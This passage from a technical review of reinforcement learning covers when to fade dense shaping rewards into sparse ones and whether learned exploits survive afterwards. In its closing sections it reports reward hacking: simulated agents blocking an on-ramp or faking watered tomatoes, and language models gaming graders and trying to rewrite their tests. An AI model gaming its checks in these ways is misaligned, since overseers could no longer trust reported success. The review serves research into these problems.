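Freitag and colleagues then varied one choice at a time on five of the tasks. To test the timing, they compared the three triggers with fixed switches at 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps, out of two million. They used soft actor-critic and a linear change over 100,000 steps. All the switches reached similar final scores except the one at 250,000 steps, which did worse but still clearly beat the baseline. They conclude that the first phase has to be long enough for the robot to learn the task, and that the exact timing matters little after that.

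Actor fit and the reward threshold produced the highest task rewards because, on a task where a simulated fish has to swim to a target, the agent never reached either threshold and the software never added the penalties. A trigger that never fires would do more harm in a fade from dense to sparse rewards, because an exploit that keeps the success rate low would also keep the dense reward in place, as it can with adaptive weights. The plateau trigger has the same weakness if it is based on the true reward, since an agent that never succeeds can't meet the minimum-performance condition. A designer can guard against this by adding a deadline after which the fade starts anyway.

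They compared an instant switch with linear and cosine fades over 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps. The results were largely similar, though longer fades tended to do slightly better. Because of this small advantage, they chose the linear fade over 200,000 steps, a tenth of the usual training run.

Freitag and colleagues also tested what the robot should carry over from the first phase, using two tasks and two random seeds. When they reset the networks at the switch, training immediately became unstable but recovered, and the final performance was similar. When they emptied the buffer instead, the rewards varied more from then on, but the final performance was again similar. They call both the trained networks and the reusable buffer vital to the method. The results support the claim that both make training more stable, but not that they improve the final policy.

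These findings may not carry over to a fade, because Freitag and colleagues add reward terms and never remove any. They expected an abrupt change to be fairly safe because the final reward includes the first one, so both push the policy in partly the same direction. In a fade, the agent loses the dense reward it learned from, and the remaining reward may arrive only once per episode. The critic's estimate also has to change much less in their experiments. If a robot earns 0.9 per step for the task and w rises from 0 to 0.5, the task's share of the estimate falls from 90 to 45, compared with a fall from 50 to 0.13 in the example above.

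Freitag and colleagues gave their mobile robot a sparse reward of 10 for reaching its goal, and normally kept this reward at full weight. In a side experiment, they let it shrink with the other task terms as w rose. Soft actor-critic then had trouble learning the task, and collecting the behaviour rewards alone became the better policy. This result supports additive schedules, which never reduce the true reward.

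### Truck driving: a curriculum that made no difference

A study from the same Swedish university, Chalmers, found almost no benefit from staging a reward. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to drive a simulated truck 2,200 metres along a motorway among 15 cars. The policy chose when to change lane, what speed to aim for and how much distance to keep, while conventional controllers steered and braked. An episode ended at the destination, in an accident or after 500 one-second steps.

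The reward was in euros. The truck paid 50 euros an hour for the driver, 0.5 euros per kilowatt-hour for electricity and 1,000 euros for a collision, a near-collision or leaving the road. It earned 2.78 euros for arriving. Pathare and colleagues trained one group of policies with PPO in three stages:

| Stage | Steps | Reward terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | Accidents and driver's pay |
| 2 | 500,000 | Stage 1 plus electricity |
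| 3 | 500,000 | Stage 2 plus payment for arriving |

Another group of policies trained on the whole reward for all 1.7 million steps. Each result is an average over five trained policies. With the costs as given, 7.15% of trips succeeded after the three stages, compared with 2.50% without them. Both groups mostly moved slowly until time ran out. The trouble began in stage 2, when the electricity cost was added. The staged policies slowed from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second, and their success rate dropped from 44.80% to 10.35%.

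Pathare and colleagues then divided the driver's pay and the electricity cost by the distance covered in each step, which makes slow driving expensive. The success rate rose to 73.50% with the staged curriculum and 73.25% without it. They conclude that the curriculum had no particular advantage.

This result conflicts less with that of Freitag and colleagues than it first appears to. Freitag and colleagues taught the task first and then added penalties for doing it badly, whereas Pathare and colleagues started with the costs and added the payment for arriving only in the last stage. Pathare and colleagues also switched stages on a fixed schedule, when between 45% and 57% of trips were succeeding, so their policies had not mastered the task. In Freitag and colleagues' tests, switching too early was the only timing choice that clearly did harm. And because Pathare and colleagues trained with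 PPO, their policies couldn't reuse earlier steps by rescoring them with the new reward.

The sizes of the rewards mattered more than their order. A perfect trip makes a profit of about 0.46 euros, so one accident cancels the profit from more than 2,000 perfect trips. In a separate experiment without stages, Pathare and colleagues multiplied the payment for arriving by a constant, which had a larger effect than any of the stages. The success rate was 3.6% at a factor of 1, 1% at a factor of 10 and 98.8% at a factor of 36. A crossover point somewhere between factors of 10 and 36 would explain this jump.

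### Tests of how long a fade should last

Few studies vary the length of a dense-to-sparse fade while holding everything else fixed. The contest and robot studies that use a fade generally report a single schedule. Park and colleagues tried switching abruptly from dense to sparse reward at three different points, all early in training. Two papers from September 2026 come closer, but neither is a clean test of a hand-made dense reward.

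Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, trained simulated robots with a learned dense reward. While the robot explores, the software builds a map of the states it has visited and trains a network to estimate how easily it can get from one state to another. The robot receives extra reward for choosing intermediate goals that are easy to reach, and for reaching them. The weight of this reward follows five stages over 20,000 episodes:

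1. It is zero while the map is still poor.
2. It rises linearly to full strength.
3. It stays there.
4. It falls linearly to zero.
5. It remains at zero to the end.

In one study, the researchers faded out the dense reward because it wasn't potential-based and so changed which policy was best. Their schedule was close to exploring first, then adding hints, then removing them. They compared it with several others on a task in which an arm pushes an object. Starting at full weight slowed learning, which they attribute to the map being unreliable early in training. Keeping the weight high late in training led to worse results than fading it out. This is direct evidence for removing a dense reward that changes the best policy, but it comes from one task, and they did not systematically vary the length of the fade.

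Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, did vary it, for language models that act as agents. The models carry out household chores in a text-based world, shop online or run simulated science experiments, and the main reward comes only for completing the task. The dense signal comes from a smaller model, the teacher, already trained on the same task. For every token (a word or part of a word) that the student model writes, the signal is

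log π_teacher − log π_student

which is positive when the teacher would have been more likely to write that token. This is guidance by imitation and not a shaping reward, but it raises the same question of when to stop.

In this comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher guided a 7-billion-parameter student for up to 150 updates. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Guidance | Chores | Shopping | Science | Average |
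|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 61.2 | 38.0 | 54.1 |
| Constant to the end | 55.2 | 61.2 | 18.5 | 45.0 |
| Step to zero after update 80 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 36.7 | 57.2 |
| Cosine fade over 80 updates | 71.4 | 71.1 | 44.0 | 62.2 |
| Linear fade over 80 | 77.9 | 68.8 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| Linear fade over 60 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 45.1 | 63.3 |
| Linear fade over 40 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 29.7 | 59.6 |
| Linear fade over 20 | 83.9 | 74.0 | 47.1 | 68.3 |
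| Weight follows the gap to the teacher | 84.4 | 76.3 | 48.4 | 69.7 |

In the last row, the weight shrinks as the student's recent success rate approaches the teacher's, and the software permanently removes the teacher once the student catches up. Huang and colleagues based this rule on an experiment in which they trained students of increasing ability for 15 more updates each, with and without guidance. Guidance helped more the further the student was behind the teacher, and it did harm once the student was ahead.

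On average, every fade beat both constant guidance and no guidance, so removing the guidance clearly helped. The evidence on shape is weaker. The step did worst of the fades, but it gave the student twice as much guidance as the linear fade because it stayed at full weight for all 80 updates. Huang and colleagues did not test a step after update 40, which would have been a fairer comparison.

The best fade length was 40 updates for shopping and 20 for the other two tasks, but these differences may largely be noise. Each figure comes from one trained model, tested on 384 episodes. At a success rate of 70%, the standard error from the episodes alone is about 2.3 points, so the gap between 75.0% and 74.0% on shopping is within sampling error. The drop to 29.7% in science is too large to be chance in the test episodes, but it may reflect variation between training runs, because fades over 20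 and 60 updates both did much better and there is no obvious reason for a length between them to fail.

On the shopping task, Huang and colleagues also ran a linear fade that ended when their own method had withdrawn the teacher, after 29 updates. It scored 65.9%, below both the 20-update fade (74.0%) and the 40-update fade (75.0%), probably because repeated training runs with the same schedule would differ by several points. If so, the adaptive weight's 1.4-point lead over the best fixed fade is too small to settle which is better. The adaptive rule does have a practical advantage, because Huang and colleagues found the 20-update fade only by trying several lengths.

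## Whether habits and exploits outlast the dense reward

When the shaping weight reaches zero, the agent keeps the network it trained on the dense reward and continues training on the true sparse reward. The true reward can then change a behaviour only if the behaviour affects the agent's score and the agent sometimes tries something else. Early training can leave habits or exploits in the final policy, or permanently change how well the network learns.

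### Habits, exploits and lost plasticity

A habit is behaviour that the true reward doesn't punish. In *CompetEvo*, Huang and colleagues finished training their fighters on the match result alone. Two gaits that win equally often earn the same final reward, so a fighter tends to keep the gait it already has. Fading depends on this persistence, because a fighter that forgot how to walk when its walking reward ended would have gained little from it. But if a more wasteful gait wins slightly more often, the agent will drift towards it. A designer who cares about the gait therefore needs a permanent reward term for it, like the effort penalties for walking robots.

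An exploit, by contrast, earns no sparse reward. Once the shaping reward is gone, the arm that learned to grip the cube and wait gets zero in every episode. Lifting the cube would earn more, but the arm can only learn this by lifting it, which it has learned not to do.

The dense stage can also change the network so that it learns more slowly afterwards, whatever the reward, an effect called loss of plasticity. In *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot arm learned the push-wall task from scratch with a success rate near 100%, but failed at it completely when the same network had first learned a different task, sweep-into.

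### How long an exploit takes to unlearn

A small model shows why exploits can be slow to disappear. It is an illustration, built on a formula from the theory of policy gradients. In each episode the agent either does the task, with probability p, or exploits, with probability 1 − p. Under the true reward, the task earns 1 and the exploit 0. The policy holds a score for each option, θ_task and θ_exploit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

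p = e^θ_task / (e^θ_task + e^θ_exploit)

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the rate at which each score changes when training follows the exact gradient. It is the option's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is the option's reward minus the policy's average reward. The average here is p, so

rate of θ_task = p (1 − p)

rate of θ_exploit = (1 − p)(0 − p) = −p (1 − p)

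The gap between the scores therefore grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p). A softmax probability changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the gap, which gives

dp/dt = 2p² (1 − p)²

When p is small, the rate is about 2p². One factor of p appears because the agent rarely tries the task, so the task rarely contributes to an update. The other appears because a given change in the scores changes a small probability by an amount proportional to that probability. At p = 0.001, learning is about 8,000 times slower than at p = 0.1.

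Integrating this equation gives the training needed to get from a starting probability p₀ to one half:

1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀]

The unit is chosen to absorb the factor of 2. With a learning rate of 0.4, one unit is 1.25 updates.

| Starting probability of doing the task | Units of training to reach one half | Chance that a batch of 100 episodes has no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 0.003% |
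| 0.01 | 108 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 90% |

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that exact softmax policy gradient always converges to the best action in a simple choice problem. After t updates, the shortfall in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy ever gives the best action. An exploit learned from the dense reward is therefore temporary in theory, but a policy that has almost stopped choosing the best action can take longer to recover than any realistic training run lasts.

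Learning speed is also proportional to Δ, the difference in reward between the task and the exploit. Starting from the same probability, a habit that loses 1% of the reward for success therefore takes 100 times as long to unlearn as an exploit that loses all of it.

The same equation describes how the agent got into the exploit. Suppose that p starts at one half and that, under the dense reward, the exploit earns D more than the task. Then p falls along the same path that it later climbs, only at a speed set by D. The recovery time is

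time spent under the dense reward × D/Δ

In the example where an arm receives 2.25 once for lifting, gripping for a whole episode earns 1,250. The ratio D/Δ is about 555, so each update at full shaping weight takes about 555 updates to undo. PPO software usually rescales advantages to a standard spread before each update, so the sizes of the gaps D and Δ matter less than in this example.

During a fade, the reward gap between exploit and task changes at every update, and the agent is back to choosing the task half the time when the gaps so far add up to zero. Suppose that success is worth 1 and that, at full weight, the exploit earns 10 more shaping reward than the task. A linear fade over 500 updates gives the same total shaping as 250 updates at full weight, so the agent returns to one half at update 2,500, which is 2,000 updates after the fade ends. A designer who stopped at update 2,000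 would see the agent still favoring the exploit and conclude that the fade had failed. A hard switch at update 250 also brings the agent back to one half at update 2,500, while a hard switch at update 500 delays this to update 5,000. In this model, the recovery time depends only on the total amount of shaping, however it is spread over time.

This favours fading early, as soon as the agent can do the task some of the time. Waiting until the dense return stops rising is riskier, because by then the agent may have perfected the exploit. In the model, though, the agent can already do the task whenever it chooses to. A real agent may need the dense reward to learn how, and if the fade comes too early, p stays low because the agent hasn't learned the task.

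### Rare successes and exploration noise

An exact policy gradient averages over every possible episode, but in practice an agent estimates it from a batch. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that when rewards are 0 or 1, the basic estimate is zero unless the batch contains a success. If each episode succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a batch of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no successes, so the agent waits about ten batches for its first useful estimate. If p is one in a million, it waits about 10,000 batches. Running more robots in parallel helps a great deal. With 4,096 episodes per batch, the chance of missing a success at p = 0.001 is below 2%.

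Exploration noise sets how low p can go. Robot policies usually draw each motor command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and training tends to shrink σ as the agent becomes more certain. Suppose starting the task requires a command at least 1 unit above the one the exploit uses. A random command is large enough 2.3% of the time when σ is 0.5, but only 0.003% of the time when σ is 0.25. An agent that has settled into an exploit with little noise has almost stopped testing alternatives, so a designer may need to keep σ above a minimum, or raise it again, when removing the dense reward.

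Another option is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. Mei and colleagues proved that it also speeds up convergence, from a shortfall that shrinks like 1/t to one that shrinks exponentially, although the policy it converges on is slightly off the best one. In the two-option model, a bonus of strength τ stops p from falling below

1 / (1 + e^(D/τ))

during the dense stage. With D at 1 and τ at 0.2, the floor is 0.7%. With D at 10 it is effectively zero, so the bonus helps only if its size is comparable to the exploit's advantage. It has a cost as well, since an agent that keeps the bonus to the end also keeps exploiting in a small share of episodes.

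### Exploits that earn part of the true reward

An exploit can be even harder to leave if it earns some true reward. Mei and Osband give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts by choosing the worst action 94% of the time, the middling one 5% and the best one 1%. It moves towards the middling action and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. Swapping the probabilities of the best and middling actions makes learning quick, as Mei and colleagues had shown. The worst action slows learning because it pulls down the average reward. This makes the middling action better than average, and the updates reinforce it more than the best action because the policy chooses it more often. Once the policy almost always chooses the middling action, the updates reinforce the best action most only if it is at least four times as likely as the worst.

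Mei and Osband's remedy weights each action's contribution by its advantage multiplied by how surprising the action is. In the extreme version, actions worse than average drop out of the update, and the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds. Their proof covers policies that store a separate score for each action. They also constructed a case in which the method fails when states share parameters, as in a neural network, but a small network trained on images of digits still recovered faster with it. The speedup comes from ignoring actions worse than the exploit, so the method wouldn't help in the two-option model, which has no such actions.

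Tasks with several steps can be worse. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses an example in which the score of the best action in a later state keeps falling until the policy has learned what to do in earlier states.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a mediocre option can delay policy gradient for an arbitrarily long time if the best option is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre option the lowest possible reward removes the delay. They tested this on a small language model whose answers each had to meet two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach both. In other cases, partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.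 By the same reasoning, ending a fade on a lifting reward that still includes credit for grasping, like the one Luo and colleagues used, gives an arm more feedback but also makes it easier for the arm to settle for grasping.

### Distance rewards that trap agents

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied traps that form even though the dense and true rewards have the same best outcome. Its agents had to reach a goal and received a single reward at the end of each episode, which was 1 if they ended within a set radius of the goal and minus the remaining distance otherwise. No failure earned more than success, so calculating the crossover weight would not reveal the traps.

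The agents still got stuck. In a two-dimensional maze, an agent trained with PPO on this reward learned to go down a corridor that ended near the goal, and it never reached the goal in any of five runs. A simulated four-legged "ant" also failed in a U-shaped maze, because it had to move away from the goal before it could approach it. In another task, the agent moved around a blank 13-by-13 grid and switched squares on or off to copy a picture. This task requires no detour, but the agent stopped switching squares altogether. If the picture has 10 filled squares, a random switch on the blank grid makes the copy worse 94% of the time, so an untrained agent learns to avoid switching before it learns which squares to switch. In a building task in the video game Minecraft, agents with the same kind of reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

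Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal and uses the end point of each as a place for the other to avoid. A failed attempt scores

min[0, (distance to the other attempt's end point) − (distance to the goal)]

Suppose the trap is 2 metres from the goal. If both attempts end there, each scores 0 − 2 = −2. If one instead ends 3 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the trap, it scores 0, the best possible score for a failure. The agent therefore scores higher by moving away from the trap, even though it ends further from the goal. The software usually leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of the update, so that training doesn't keep reinforcing behaviour that ends in the trap. It keeps that attempt if it succeeded or if the two ended near each other.

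This reward also fades without a schedule. Once the agent usually succeeds, the other attempt's end point is the goal. The two distances are then equal, so a failure scores 0 and a success 1, which is the sparse reward. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry reached the goal in all five runs in both mazes. Methods that learned from the sparse reward alone were much less reliable, and one that added a reward for curiosity found the ant's goal in two of five runs.

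The method needs a distance that defines success, control over the starting state and complete episodes between updates. In the longest U-shaped mazes, it worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for including the closer attempt. Trott and colleagues kept each reward in place throughout training, so their experiments show the traps but don't measure how long they last after the distance reward is gone. The two-option model suggests that a trapped agent would stay trapped, since every attempt that ends in the corridor earns zero under the sparse reward. On the grid, an off-policy method that took random actions by design gradually learned the task from a distance reward, while PPO never did, which supports the link with exploration.

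### Networks that learn less readily

Early experience can also have a lasting effect in off-policy methods because they reuse it so often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes primacy bias, a term that Nikishin and colleagues introduced in 2022 for a network's tendency to overfit its earliest data. The replay buffer starts almost empty, so the network trains on the first steps again and again. If a buffer keeps everything and the software draws 256 stored steps at random after each of a million new ones, a step stored at step 1,000 is drawn about 1,770 times on average, and one stored halfway through about 177 times. In a fade, the agent collects those heavily used early steps while the dense reward dominates. Recomputing their rewards corrects the stored values, but the steps still show mostly what the agent did under the dense reward.

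The same survey lists several ways a network can lose its capacity to learn: some units stop responding, its parameters grow, or its internal features become less varied. These don't always occur together, and *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training. The tests tracked the critic on a simulated four-legged runner and a walking humanoid, both with noisy observations. When networks were reset periodically, the drop after each reset became smaller. If this holds for faded rewards, most of the damage happens while the dense reward is still at or near full weight, and ending the fade gently can't prevent it. The paper also links gradual declines in performance to plasticity loss, and sudden collapses to unstable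 critic estimates. An agent that fails abruptly at a hard switch is therefore more likely to have unstable critic estimates than a network that has lost plasticity.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, connect lost plasticity to exploration noise. For PPO with Gaussian policies, they proved under fairly mild assumptions that as the policy's standard deviation σ shrinks, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the loss at least in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ roughly doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature, so a learning rate that was safe early on can become too large. Their benchmark tests and a trial on a physical seven-joint arm support the link, and they argue that several known remedies for plasticity loss work partly by keeping σ high. Low noise therefore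 makes success rarer for an agent stuck in an exploit, and makes the updates after a success less reliable.

The closest recent work on changing training conditions varies the tasks, not the reward. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on physics puzzles chosen according to the agent's progress. Over two billion steps, the networks' parameters grew, their features became less varied, and the critic got worse at ranking outcomes, most of all on the largest puzzles. Limiting the size of the parameters and changing how the critic represents its estimates improved results under three different ways of choosing puzzles, without changing the curriculum. On the largest puzzles, most of the gain came from limiting the parameters. The researchers don't claim to have shown that these changes in the network cause the decline.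 Still, their results suggest that when an agent stalls after the dense reward is gone, the fading schedule may not be the cause.

### Moving a trained network to a new objective

Ahn and colleagues studied a case closer to a reward switch, because each new task brought a new objective. They chose 24 simulated arm tasks that a network could learn almost perfectly from scratch in 3 million steps. In 780 runs with PPO and soft actor-critic, they trained a network on one task and then continued training it on another. Success on the second task dropped sharply for some pairs of tasks and little for others. The drop was generally larger with PPO.

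Loss of plasticity doesn't explain the pattern well. In the sequence that failed at push-wall, some standard indicators pointed to a damaged network and others to a healthy one. Four published remedies for plasticity loss left success on push-wall far below the level reached when training from scratch. The same networks then did much better on a third task, window-close, which a network that had lost its plasticity should also have failed. Performance depended on which task came before which, an effect known as negative transfer.

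Fading out the dense reward keeps the task the same, so most of what the agent learned in the dense stage should still be useful, and negative transfer should be milder than between different tasks. Exploits are the exception, because an agent that has learned one, such as an arm that keeps a cube still on the table, has in effect learned a different task.

Ahn and colleagues addressed this by resetting the networks before each new task. A reset would erase an exploit, but it would also erase the skills learned from the dense reward. They therefore trained a second policy to imitate the actions of both the new network and the earlier ones, using stored examples. A designer could use a similar imitation term to preserve a walking gait after its reward is removed, but the term would also preserve any exploit in the stored examples. Freitag and colleagues studied the reverse case, starting with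 task terms and then adding penalties, and found that resetting the networks at the switch caused only brief instability.

Without protection, a useful skill can disappear even while the measured reward improves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case in which a policy starts with at least a one-in-six chance of choosing the best response. Under exact policy-gradient training, its reward rises steadily while the chance of the best response falls to almost zero, and the time needed to recover grows exponentially with the required accuracy. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow improvement is too weak to preserve the best response. They instead penalise distance from a recent version of the policy, which they keep updating. The result comes from a theory of language-model training with a single choice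 per episode, but it is relevant to fading because it shows that a rising return doesn't guarantee that the agent is getting closer to solving the task.

### Correcting a faulty reward

Other researchers start with a reward that agents are known to exploit and then repair it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses four simulated problems. In one, an agent that controls some of the cars on a motorway is rewarded for average speed and learns to block the on-ramp so that nobody else can join. In another, an agent that should water tomatoes can instead stand where they all appear watered.

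The method uses preferences between the agent's behaviour and a reference policy's to learn a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering it where it was too high. The preferences came from the true reward in the simulator, not from people. After repeated corrections, the policies beat the reference policy in all four problems and did at least as well as every alternative method. So repairing a small part of a reward can restore good behaviour. But the policies were scored by their return under the true reward, which doesn't measure how often the original exploit survives. The result also shows whether exploits persist only to the extent that the policy that learned the exploit is the one trained on the repaired reward, since a fresh policy has no exploit to unlearn.

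Language models offer further evidence, though they start with broad abilities and their exploits are ways of gaming a grader. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 605 examples of gaming a test, mixed with ordinary data. On a scale from 0 to 100, its tendency to game new tasks was 63.5, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the bad examples made no difference, but replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points, about half of the gap. This was training on examples rather than on a reward, but it suggests that removing the encouragement does less than showing the model the right behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) intervened during reinforcement learning instead, adding penalties whenever another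 model spotted a new exploit. This suppressed patterns that otherwise spread to most responses. For a model that has already learned to game its reward, *IR³* (2026) proposes either continuing training on a cleaned-up reward or actively penalising the exploit. A low rate of cheating at one checkpoint doesn't prove that the behaviour has gone. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that tried to rewrite their tests and failed, went back to solving problems honestly, and later succeeded at the rewriting. The faulty reward was still in force, so this is not evidence of persistence after a correction.

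### What the fading experiments measure

Most experiments on fading compare agents whose dense reward faded out with agents that kept it. This comparison can show that fading helped, but not that the old habit disappeared. The fighters that Bansal and colleagues trained with a fading reward might still have stood and waited too often, only less often than the control group. The natural comparison would be an agent that never received the standing bonus, but a humanoid trained that way would hardly learn to stand.

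Surviving exploits are easier to rule out when the success rate is high. Luo and colleagues switched robot arms from a dense to a sparse reward, and the arms then lifted the block in 99% of attempts, so at most 1% of attempts could have ended in a surviving exploit. The arms could still have kept habits such as an unnecessarily slow approach. The result is also weak evidence that a policy can recover from an exploit, because the dense reward never strongly encouraged the arms to avoid the task. When success stays low, the cause is harder to identify. In *EaDex*, most attempts failed even with the fade, possibly because of leftover imitation, difficult tasks or too little training.

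Choi and colleagues came closest to measuring whether habits persist. Their humanoid kept its efficient walk, a habit they wanted, after the guidance ended. But the ordinary walking reward also penalised effort, so it may have helped to maintain the gait.

A direct test would use a dense reward with a known exploit and count how often the agent uses the exploit, first when the dense reward ends and then at regular intervals. Varying the length of the dense stage would test the two-option model, which predicts that a stage twice as long takes about twice as long to undo. Some runs could continue with a fresh network that learns from the same stored experience. If those runs recover much faster, the old network was slowing recovery, but if they recover no faster, it is more likely that the stored experience contains too few successes.
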